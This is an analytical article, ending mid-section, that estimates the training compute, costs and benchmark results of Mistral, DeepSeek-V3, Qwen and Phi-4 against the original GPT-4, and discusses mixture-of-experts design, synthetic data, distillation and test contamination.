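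The score is also easier to interpret than Llama 3.3's. According to Weights & Biases' *Mistral AI Introduces Mistral Small 3*, Mistral used neither reinforcement learning nor synthetic data. If so, the compute total does not leave out compute that a larger model used to write training examples. However, both the comparison with Llama 3.3 and the test scores come from Mistral.

In December 2025, Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced Mistral Large 3, which returned to a mixture of experts. Its total size and active share are close to those of DeepSeek-V3. Training it on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 would have taken 3.6e24 FLOP, but Mistral again did not say how many tokens it used.

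The other line, Ministral 3, consists of dense models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Mistral removed parameters from Mistral Small 3.1, an updated version of Small 3, then trained the smaller models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens to reproduce Small 3.1's output probabilities. At 3 trillion tokens, training the 14B model took about 2.5e23 FLOP, 1/83 of GPT-4's total. Running the 24-billion-parameter Small 3.1 over the same text would add 1.4e23. A developer without the larger model would also have to train it, which took Mistral at least 1.15e24 FLOP, based on Lample's figure.

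### DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with open weights and an unusually detailed technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.3e24 FLOP

This is 1/6.4 of the estimate for GPT-4 and about half of what Llama 3 70B took. The 6ND rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention layers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper, gives about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the higher figure comes to 3.7e24 FLOP, or 1/5.7 of the GPT-4 estimate. The paper also gives 394 billion operations per token for a dense model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

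The hardware figures support this total, which many people doubted because it was so low. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million chip-hours in total. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that the chips must have run at about 23% of their top speed to perform 3e24 operations in that time, which is low for a dense model but believable for a mixture of experts. At full speed, they could have performed at most 1.4e25 operations, still less than GPT-4's estimated total.

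*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches nearly the same result from general formulas for training compute. The formulas predict 2.9e24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours including the later training stages. The calculation takes the model's size from DeepSeek, so it only checks that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. GPT-4's compute is more uncertain. If it was between half and double Epoch's estimate, DeepSeek-V3 used between about a third and a thirteenth as much.

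How well V3 matched GPT-4 depends on whether the models are compared before or after post-training. GPT-4's scores on the first seven tests in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and are for the base model, while its scores on MATH and GPQA are for the finished assistant. The middle column gives the scores for V3's base model.

| Test | Original GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3, base | DeepSeek-V3, post-trained |
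|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| DROP (reading) | 80.9 | 89.0 | 91.6 |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 65.2% | – |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 89.3% | – |
| ARC (school science) | 96.3% | 95.3% | – |
| WinoGrande | 87.5% | 84.9% | – |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 95.3% | 88.9% | – |
| MATH | 52.9% | 61.6% | 90.2% (500 problems) |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7% or 39% | – | 59.1% |

As a base model, V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on only two of the seven tests for which OpenAI published base-model scores. The two models effectively tied on HumanEval, and the GSM8K comparison is unfair to V3 because OpenAI included some of that test's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. V3's lower HellaSwag score is a real shortfall unless DeepSeek and OpenAI graded the test differently. On MMLU, V3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4 with the same number of examples in the prompt, which no Llama 3 base model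 did, including the one with 405 billion parameters.

After post-training, V3 was well ahead of the original GPT-4 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek achieved part of this lead by fine-tuning V3 on worked solutions from one of its R1-series reasoning models. Before this fine-tuning, the base model already scored almost 9 points higher on MATH than the finished GPT-4.

### Savings in operations and savings per operation

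DeepSeek's report describes many methods, but only some of them reduce the compute needed for training. Others lower the cost of each operation or of answering users. Commentators often list them all together as reasons why V3 was cheap.

| Method | Fewer operations for the same score? | Cheaper operations in training? | Cheaper to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained experts | Yes | No, they make communication harder | Yes |
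| Multi-token prediction | Probably | No | Optional |
| Compressed attention | Perhaps, through better quality | No | Yes, less memory |
| 8-bit arithmetic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | No | Yes | – |
| Better training data | Yes | No | No |

Fine-grained experts are the main design change that saves operations. TechTalks' *Under the hood* (2025) explains that DeepSeek divided the standard experts into smaller, more specialised ones. In 58 of its layers, V3 has 256 small experts, and the router picks eight for each token. One more expert in each of these layers processes every token, so that the others need not all learn the same common patterns. V3 thus activates 5.5% of its parameters for each token, compared with 28% for Mixtral. The small experts also allow more combinations. Mixtral's router can form 28 pairs from its eight experts, while choosing eight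 from 256 gives about 4 × 10^14 combinations. DeepSeek restricts the choice somewhat to limit traffic between machines.

A mixture of experts does not by itself explain V3's saving over GPT-4, since GPT-4 reportedly used one too, according to TechTalks. If GPT-4 did, V3's advantage comes from a better version of the same design and from other changes between 2022 and 2024.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one, which gives the model more to learn from at each position in the text. The module that makes this extra prediction has 14 billion parameters and adds some compute to training. Training this way improved scores in DeepSeek's tests, and users can discard the module afterwards.

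**Compressed attention**, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention, mainly saves memory. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*, compressed attention shrinks this store by about 93% compared with standard attention. One chip can therefore serve more users at once, but the model performs more arithmetic when it generates text. According to Epoch AI, V3 does as much arithmetic for attention as for all its other active parameters once the text is about 5,000 tokens long. Llama 3 70B doesn't reach that point until about 50,000 tokens.

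Compressed attention could still have lowered the compute requirement indirectly. In DeepSeek's experiments with an earlier model, V2, it gave better scores than the other common ways of shrinking the store. Epoch is unsure how far to trust those experiments, which compared the methods within DeepSeek's own models. Outside confirmation would make the result more convincing.

**8-bit arithmetic** speeds up training but does not reduce the FLOP count. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications for V3 with 8-bit numbers, which its chips can process about twice as fast, and kept more precision where rounding errors would have done harm. It reported that this changed the training error by less than 0.25%. V3 was among the first large open-weight models trained this way, but Patel and colleagues say that leading American laboratories had already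 been doing so for some time.

DeepSeek needed such savings because a mixture of experts wastes much of a chip's time. Each chip holds only some of the experts, so it must send many tokens to other chips and wait for the results. In a dense model, the arithmetic per token grows with the number of parameters, which keeps the chips busy. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) shows that this isn't true of V3, which has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, counting the extra prediction module. V3 therefore needs many machines but gives each one little to calculate.

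Epoch AI calculated that sending every token to its eight experts once in each layer would take more than 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two networks. Training requires several such exchanges, which together could have taken longer than the actual 55-day run. DeepSeek had chips calculate while data was in transit, and steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips with faster connections. Even so, the chips ran at only 23% of their top speed. V3 used half as many operations as Llama 3 70B, but Llama, a dense model, ran more efficiently, so V3 saved less chip time than that ratio suggests.

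The contribution of better data is harder to determine. In early 2025, Epoch AI attributed V3's lead over Llama 3 70B mostly to design and considered a data advantage likely but unproven. According to a later post in Epoch AI's newsletter, design changes are unlikely to account for the very large efficiency gains in language models generally. The post uses V3 as its example because V3 does not look radically different from OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, and it credits most of the improvement to cleaner and better-targeted training text. DeepSeek published V3's design in detail but said much less about its training text, so nobody outside the company can repeat the run and change only the design or only the data.

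Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek also trained on some text from OpenAI's models, though they don't say how much. If they are right, V3 benefited from a stronger model's computation, which its own 3.3e24 FLOP does not include. Text written by ChatGPT was common on the web by 2024, so a developer could have collected some unintentionally.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, according to DeepSeek's report. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made the model famous. Pre-training accounts for about $5.3 million, and the rest went on post-training and teaching the model to handle long documents.

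The sum is therefore what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, the collection of training data and the purchase of the chips, which DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned. Many news reports in January 2025 nonetheless presented it as the cost of developing the model, or compared it with the entire budgets of American companies.

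In the best-known correction, Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and that its servers represented about $1.6 billion of investment, with another $944 million in operating costs. They also thought it had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. The 2,048 chips in the V3 run would be about 4% of that stock. These are outside estimates by a firm that sells market analysis. They describe what the companies owned, so the $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3, and neither is the $5.6 million.

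Several newspapers also reported the $5.6 million as the cost of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025. Epoch estimated that the additional training for R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put it at $294,000, again counting only chip time.

None of these corrections casts doubt on the figure for the final run. Epoch found no sign that DeepSeek had understated it and said it was, if anything, high for such a model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* calls V3 extremely good for its compute, but argues that the price of a final run is the wrong way to judge what frontier development costs. Amodei, a competitor, accepted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models in some respects at lower cost.

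A fairer comparison is between the two final training runs. GPT-4 reportedly cost around $100 million to train, about 18 times as much as V3. Its training used 6.4 times as many operations. The remaining factor of about 2.8 must come from V3's lower cost per operation, thanks to newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic, and from differences in what the two cost figures include. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, repeating GPT-4's training would have cost about $34 million.

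A developer who wants to match V3 also needs to run fewer experiments than DeepSeek did. The $5.6 million excludes the cost of DeepSeek's experiments. Patel and colleagues report that compressed attention alone took a team several months to develop. DeepSeek published the method, so others can use it without repeating most of that work.

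## Qwen: successive generations compared

The Qwen models make it easier to separate the effects of design and data because their developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, published sizes and token counts for several generations, released the weights and ran many of the same tests on old and new models. Qwen3-30B-A3B (April 2025) was trained with about a twelfth of the compute of Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) and outscored it. That ratio overstates the progress between generations, because the older model is dense and the newer one is a mixture of experts.

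### Four models against GPT-4

Qwen2-72B was trained on 7 trillion tokens (Yang, Yang et al., *Qwen2 Technical Report*, 2024). Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 18 trillion (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024), and Qwen3 on 36 trillion (Yang, Li et al., *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
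| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72 billion | 7 trillion | 3.0e24 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8e24 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5e24 | 16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 3 billion of 30 billion | 36 trillion | 6.5e23 | 3% |

Alibaba rounds the last model's active parameters to 3 billion. With 3.3 billion, its training compute would be 7.1e23 FLOP, but either figure gives about a thirtieth of GPT-4's compute.

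The next table gives the base models' scores, except that GPT-4's on MATH and GPQA are again for the finished assistant.

| Test | Original GPT-4 | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 84.2% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 81.4% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 64.6% | 59.1% | 58.5% | – |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 89.0% | 91.5% | 92.9% | 91.8% |
| MATH | 52.9% | 50.9% | 62.1% | 57.7% | 59.0% |
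| GPQA | 35.7% or 39% (Diamond) | 37.4% | 45.9% | 48.0% | 43.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B almost fully matches GPT-4. It is level with GPT-4 on MMLU and GSM8K and ahead on MATH and GPQA. It trails by 8 points on HumanEval, but that test is small enough that the gap could be due to chance. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, trained with slightly less compute than Qwen2.5-72B, had trailed GPT-4 on every test for which Meta gave both scores.

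Qwen3-30B-A3B is still 5 points short of GPT-4 on MMLU. But Llama 3 8B, trained a year earlier with almost the same compute, scored only 66.6% on MMLU and 20.5% on MATH when Alibaba tested the base version in the same way.

### A twelfth of the compute and higher scores

Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer directly or, in what Alibaba calls thinking mode, write out its reasoning first. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5-32B and released in March 2025. In the table, AIME is an American school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU with corrected answers, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems.

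| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct | Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 86.8 | 84.1 | 89.5 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 54.8 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 83.6 | 89.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.9 | 32.8 | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 70.9 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.7 | 29.8 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 83.9 |

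*Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores for both models on 23 tests. In thinking mode, the newer model beats Qwen2.5-72B on all of them. When it answers directly, it wins 15 and loses 8, and the losses are mostly on tests of knowledge or of languages other than English.

The base models are much closer. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher on only 5 of 15 tests, 3 of them in programming, and its average is 0.6 points lower. The small model was therefore roughly level with the large one after pre-training, and it gained the big lead seen in the finished versions later.

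QwQ-32B supports this reading. It started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from September 2024, and new post-training alone brought it to almost exactly the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B in thinking mode. By comparison, Alibaba's ordinary assistant version of the same base model scored 18.8 on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-72B would presumably have gained as much from the same post-training. The twelvefold saving and the jump in reasoning are therefore largely separate developments that reached users in the same model.

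Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model, clearly outperforms the original GPT-4 in mathematics and science, even when it answers directly. Alibaba did not test the original GPT-4, so the comparison on general knowledge has to use GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 87.0 on MMLU-Redux, which is above the small model's score when it answers directly and below its score when it reasons first. GPT-4o was about as good as GPT-4 on ordinary MMLU, or slightly better, so Qwen3-30B-A3B probably matches GPT-4 on general knowledge only when it writes out its reasoning.

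### Most of the saving came from the mixture of experts

Alibaba also trained dense Qwen3 models on the same 36 trillion tokens, so we can separate the effect of the new design from that of the other changes. Qwen3-32B took 6.9e24 FLOP, only 11% less than Qwen2.5-72B, and its base version scored higher on 10 of 15 tests. Alibaba rates Qwen3-14B, which took 3.0e24 FLOP, as comparable to Qwen2.5-32B, which took 3.5e24. In both cases Alibaba roughly halved the parameters and doubled the training text, so the product of the two barely changed.

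The mixture of experts made a much bigger difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the dense Qwen3-14B on 10 of 15 base tests while using 4.7 times less compute. The full factor of 12 between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B breaks down as

2.25 × 1.14 × 4.67 ≈ 12.

The factor of 2.25 comes from moving from Qwen2.5-72B down to Qwen2.5-32B, which scores somewhat lower on most tests. Moving from there to Qwen3-14B gives the factor of 1.14, and the change of design gives the 4.67. Qwen2.5-32B is a fairer comparison for the small model, which scores higher than it on 8 of the 15 base tests. Compared with Qwen2.5-32B, the small model reduces training compute by a factor of 5.3.

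Even the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B mixes a new generation with a new design. The older generation also had a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen2.5-Turbo, which Alibaba sold as a service but did not release. With 6 billion active parameters, it took 6.5e23 FLOP to train if it saw the full 18 trillion tokens, the same as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer base model scored 2 to 13 points higher on all 15 tests, so there was real progress at equal compute, but much less than the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B suggests. In November 2024, the finished Qwen2.5-Turbo scored 81.1% on MATH and 86.6% on HumanEval, far above the original GPT-4, with about a thirtieth of GPT-4's training compute.

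The dense models probably understate the gains from better data. Qwen3-14B saw about 2,600 tokens per parameter, so Alibaba, like Meta, gave up some training efficiency for a model that takes less compute to run.

### What Alibaba changed between generations

The most visible change between generations is the amount of training text, but an experiment with Qwen2 suggests that more text alone does little to improve a model. Yang and colleagues loosened their quality filter and collected 12 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion. The model trained on 12 trillion tokens was not significantly better, so they used the 7-trillion-token set for the larger models.

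For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used the previous generation's models to score and sort the training text. It found that the web data contained too much text from online shopping, social media and entertainment, much of which was repetitive or machine-made. Alibaba reduced the share of this text and increased the share of science, technology and academic writing. It also added text from its specialised mathematics and programming collections, along with synthetic data that Qwen2-72B and its mathematics version generated and other models filtered.

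Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-32B can be compared at nearly equal training compute. Qwen2.5-32B took 15% more and came out three months later. Its base model scored higher than Qwen2-72B's on 12 of the 22 tests in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. Its largest gains included 11 points on GPQA and 7 on MATH, but it scored 6 points lower on HumanEval and 1 point lower on MMLU. The new training data seems to have improved mathematics and science without raising all scores. The design of the dense models hardly changed, so it can't account for much of the difference.

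Qwen3 relied on older models even more. Alibaba used one Qwen2.5 model to read text out of PDF documents and another to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. General, mathematical and programming versions of Qwen2.5 wrote trillions more in the form of textbooks, exercises, instructions and code. Pre-training then ran in three stages:

1. More than 30 trillion tokens of general text in 119 languages.
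2. About 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text.
3. Hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents, to extend the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Alibaba reports no experiment that removes one of these changes at full scale, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

Alibaba post-trained the largest model of each type, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, in four stages, including reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. It trained the smaller models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, to imitate these two instead. Alibaba first trained each small model on the large models' answers. It then had the small model generate its own answers and adjusted the model so that its next-token probabilities moved closer to a large model's.

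Alibaba compared two ways of training Qwen3-8B, starting from the same partly trained model, which scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and raised the score to 67.6. Learning from a larger model's probabilities took 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth as many, and raised it to 74.4. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90% with reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% with learning from the larger model. The comparison covered only mathematics and programming questions.

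### Compute that the training total leaves out

The low-compute route requires a large model for the small one to learn from. Qwen3-235B-A22B took 4.8e24 FLOP, over seven times as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B. A developer without an existing large model would have to train both, for a total of 5.4e24 FLOP, about 70% of Qwen2.5-72B's training compute and a quarter of GPT-4's.

Generating the synthetic text also took compute. A model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1.4e23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, a fifth of the compute used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. Alibaba does not give the exact amount of synthetic text or the sizes of the models that generated it, and it used the text for all eight Qwen3 models. The base models benefit from this text, unlike the transfer in post-training, so comparing base models does not exclude its effect.

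Then there is the compute spent on answers. To complete the late-2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 60 million tokens in thinking mode, while Qwen2.5-72B wrote about 8.5 million. At two operations per active parameter, that is

2 × 3e9 × 60e6 = 3.6e17 FLOP, against 2 × 72e9 × 8.5e6 = 1.2e18 FLOP.

The newer model wrote seven times as much text with less than a third of the arithmetic. Attention over long texts adds to both totals and narrows the gap. Users did not save money, because sellers charged around $0.60 per million tokens for the newer model and $0.40 for the older one, which made the newer model's answers about ten times as expensive. The newer model's higher scores in thinking mode did not come from shifting arithmetic from training to use, at least in comparison with so large a dense model.

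### Did Qwen2.5 learn the test questions?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5 had memorised test questions by giving it the start of mathematics problems and letting it continue. The table shows how often a model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version specialised in mathematics.

| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
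|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competition, 83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets appeared after Qwen2.5's release. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH problems, though the truncated text often lacked the information needed to solve them. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2% correctly. Mathematical skill can't explain how a model completes an unseen question word for word, so these results are strong evidence that many of the older problems were in the training data.

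Wu and colleagues also argue that memorisation explains why other researchers could improve Qwen's MATH scores by rewarding it at random. They repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought a reliable gain, and concluded that random rewards on MATH had only brought out memorised answers. This conclusion is less secure, because long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. The experiment also showed that the Qwen model had real ability, since training with correct rewards took it beyond the best of 16 attempts it had made before training, which Llama did not achieve.

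Alibaba had described its safeguard before the accusation. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, it removed a training passage if the passage and a test item shared at least 13 tokens in the same order, not necessarily adjacent, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter text. Such a filter should catch exact copies, which is hard to reconcile with the completions, and Alibaba's description does not explain them.

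Wu and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters, so the effect of memorisation on Qwen2.5-72B's scores is unknown. They report similar memorisation in Qwen3, so comparisons between generations may be less distorted than those with GPT-4. All these models' MATH scores deserve less weight than their scores on newer problems. Qwen2.5-72B scored 15.0 and GPT-4o scored 7.6 on AIME 2025, which did not exist when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Both had scored about 4 points higher on the 2024 problems, so Qwen's lead over GPT-4o did not depend on any training on those problems.

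## Phi-4 and other models trained on the output of larger ones

For Qwen3, Alibaba mixed trillions of model-written tokens into a much larger body of other text. Microsoft made model-written text the main part of the training data for Phi-4, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters released in December 2024. Phi-4 beat the original GPT-4 in mathematics and science with about a twenty-fifth as much training compute. But Microsoft used GPT-4o as a teacher model, and if all the compute used to train GPT-4o is counted, Phi-4 saved none.

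### What Phi-4 took to train

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, put the pre-training at about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 14e9 × 10e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP,

or 4% of the estimate for GPT-4. A later stage on longer documents used 250 billion tokens and added another 2.5% to Phi-4's total.

The hardware figures fit this. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), lists the training run at 9.8 trillion tokens and 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, which is about 970,000 chip-hours. To finish in that time, each chip had to average 2.4e14 operations a second, a little over half the best speed Meta reported for Llama 3. Even at Meta's best speed, that many chip-hours would have produced 1.4e24 FLOP, a fifteenth of GPT-4's training compute.

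### How Microsoft made the training text

Before Phi-4, Microsoft tried the idea on a small scale with phi-1.5, for which it generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text from 20,000 topics, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). For Phi-4, it built 50 kinds of synthetic dataset, each with its own sequence of prompts.

Microsoft started with passages from web pages, books and code that it had selected for their educational value. A language model rewrote each passage as an exercise, a discussion or a worked problem, then criticised its own draft and revised it. For programming, a model often read an existing program and wrote the task that the program solves. Where possible, Microsoft ran the generated code against tests.

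Microsoft also collected tens of millions of questions that people had written, which helped Phi-4 much more than synthetic questions did. Many came without a reliable answer, so the company had a model answer each question several times. Microsoft discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if none did. It treated the most common answer to each remaining question as correct.

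| Kind of text | Share of pre-training | Different tokens | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by models | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

More than half of the tokens used to pre-train Phi-4 were written by models, though only 580 billion of them were unique. In smaller runs with a fixed number of training tokens, models trained on 12 passes over this synthetic text scored higher on MMLU than models trained on 4 passes plus more new web text.

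Abdin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a mathematics solution. A person who has worked out the answer elsewhere may write it first, so a model training on that text has to predict the answer before seeing any working. A model-written solution proceeds one step at a time, which makes each token easier to predict from the ones before it. Such a solution also looks more like the answers that the model being trained will later have to write.

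Microsoft measured a drawback of synthetic text by training a 13-billion-parameter model on nothing else. Compared with the earlier Phi-3 model of similar size, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Making rewritten web pages half of the mix narrowed the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points. Microsoft therefore kept some ordinary web pages in Phi-4's training data, even though a mix with more synthetic text scored slightly higher on average.

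### GPT-4o as teacher and judge

Abdin and colleagues describe GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher. In post-training, for example, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o graded the answers for accuracy, style and detail. Microsoft used the grades to form about 850,000 pairs of better and worse answers and trained Phi-4 to prefer the better ones.

An earlier round of post-training used known correct answers instead of GPT-4o's judgement. Microsoft cut solutions off at various points, had a model finish them many times from each point, and measured how often the final answer was right. A single token sometimes changed this success rate sharply. Microsoft then trained Phi-4 to prefer tokens that raised the rate over tokens that lowered it. This round raised the GPQA score from 47.3% to 53.6% and the MATH score from 77.1% to 80.5%.

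GPT-4o scored 50.6% and 74.6% on those two tests, so Phi-4 outscored the model that generated training data for it. Microsoft takes this as evidence that its methods go beyond copying. Checking against correct answers is a plausible reason, because it gives Phi-4 information that GPT-4o's own output lacks. But Phi-4 scored lower than GPT-4o on the other 11 of the 13 tests in Microsoft's comparison.

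### Where Phi-4 matched GPT-4

Microsoft did not test the original GPT-4, whose scores below come from the sources already described. It ran the first five tests with OpenAI's simple-evals code, which is also the source of the GPT-4 Turbo scores. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Test | Original GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 86.7% | 88.1% | 84.8% |
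| HumanEval | 67.0% | 88.2% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| MATH | 52.9% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 80.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7% or 39% | 49.3% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| DROP (reading) | 80.9 | – | 80.9 | 75.5 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | – | – | 84.8 | 63.0 |

Phi-4 scores well above the original GPT-4 on MATH, GPQA and HumanEval and just below it on MMLU. It also beats GPT-4 Turbo on MATH and GPQA. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result, because in Microsoft's tests Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on the November 2024 AMC school competitions, which took place after Microsoft had collected the training data.

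Phi-4's GPQA score is unusually high for so little compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond. Qwen2.5-14B, a model of the same size trained with about 1.5e24 FLOP, scored 42.9% on GPQA in Microsoft's tests. Phi-4 beat it on 9 of 12 public tests with little more than half the compute.

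Factual recall is Phi-4's clearest weakness. Its SimpleQA score is very low, partly because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and the base model scored higher. But Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible-sounding name. Abdin and colleagues attribute such errors to the model's size and say a search engine would reduce them but not eliminate them.

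Qwen2.5-14B is about the same size as Phi-4 and scored 78.7 on IFEval, so size doesn't explain Phi-4's weakness in following instructions. Microsoft had aimed its synthetic text at questions and reasoning, and Phi-4 often fails to keep to a required table layout or list format. Phi-4's DROP score was 86.1, above GPT-4's, before the round of training on GPT-4o's grades, and 75.5 at the end. The final score may reflect how the model words its answers more than how well it reads.

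### Two ways to learn from a larger model

In its original sense, distillation means training a student model on a teacher's output probabilities. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". In ordinary training, the student has to predict "Canberra", and the error it tries to reduce is

−log q(Canberra),

where q is the probability the student gave to that word. A teacher that processes the same sentence might give 90% to Canberra, 6% to Sydney and tiny amounts to thousands of other tokens. In distillation, the student tries to match all of these probabilities, and the error becomes

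−[0.90 × log q(Canberra) + 0.06 × log q(Sydney) + …].

The student now also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Paris. Each token carries more information, so the student can reach a given score with fewer tokens, which lowers D in the 6ND rule. The student can often also be smaller, which lowers N.

This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it suits developers who own a large model or can download one. Training on generated text requires only the teacher's answers, which many companies sell. It saves compute because the text can be cleaner, more relevant and more fully explained than most web pages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people now commonly call this distillation too.

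A smaller model can learn a larger model's way of reasoning from relatively little text. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, its reasoning model, which comes to 4 billion tokens at around 5,000 tokens each. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, if Anthropic's count of exchanges is right and each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long.

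### Counting the teacher's compute

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that adds the teacher's compute to the student's:

total = training the student + running the teacher + training the teacher

If the teacher already exists, the compute used to train it can be left out of the total. If the developer has to train the teacher but stores its output for many students, the compute used to run the teacher is negligible per student. If the developer trains a teacher for a single student, the total includes training the teacher, running it, and training the student.

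Qwen2.5-14B, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's output, makes a good example because most of the figures are public. Alibaba's pre-training took

6 × 14e9 × 18e12 = 1.5e24 FLOP.

R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating the 4 billion tokens took 2 × 37e9 × 4e9 = 3.0e20 FLOP, and one pass of training on them took another 3.4e20. Both amounts are tiny, and the first would still be tiny if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for each one it kept. Training R1 took about 4e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, more than twice the student's total training compute.

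The table also shows Phi-4, but its figures are much rougher. They assume that GPT-4o wrote all 580 billion synthetic tokens, that it uses 200 billion parameters per token, as Erdil suggested, and that training GPT-4o took 3.8e25 FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates. Percentages are shares of GPT-4's training compute.

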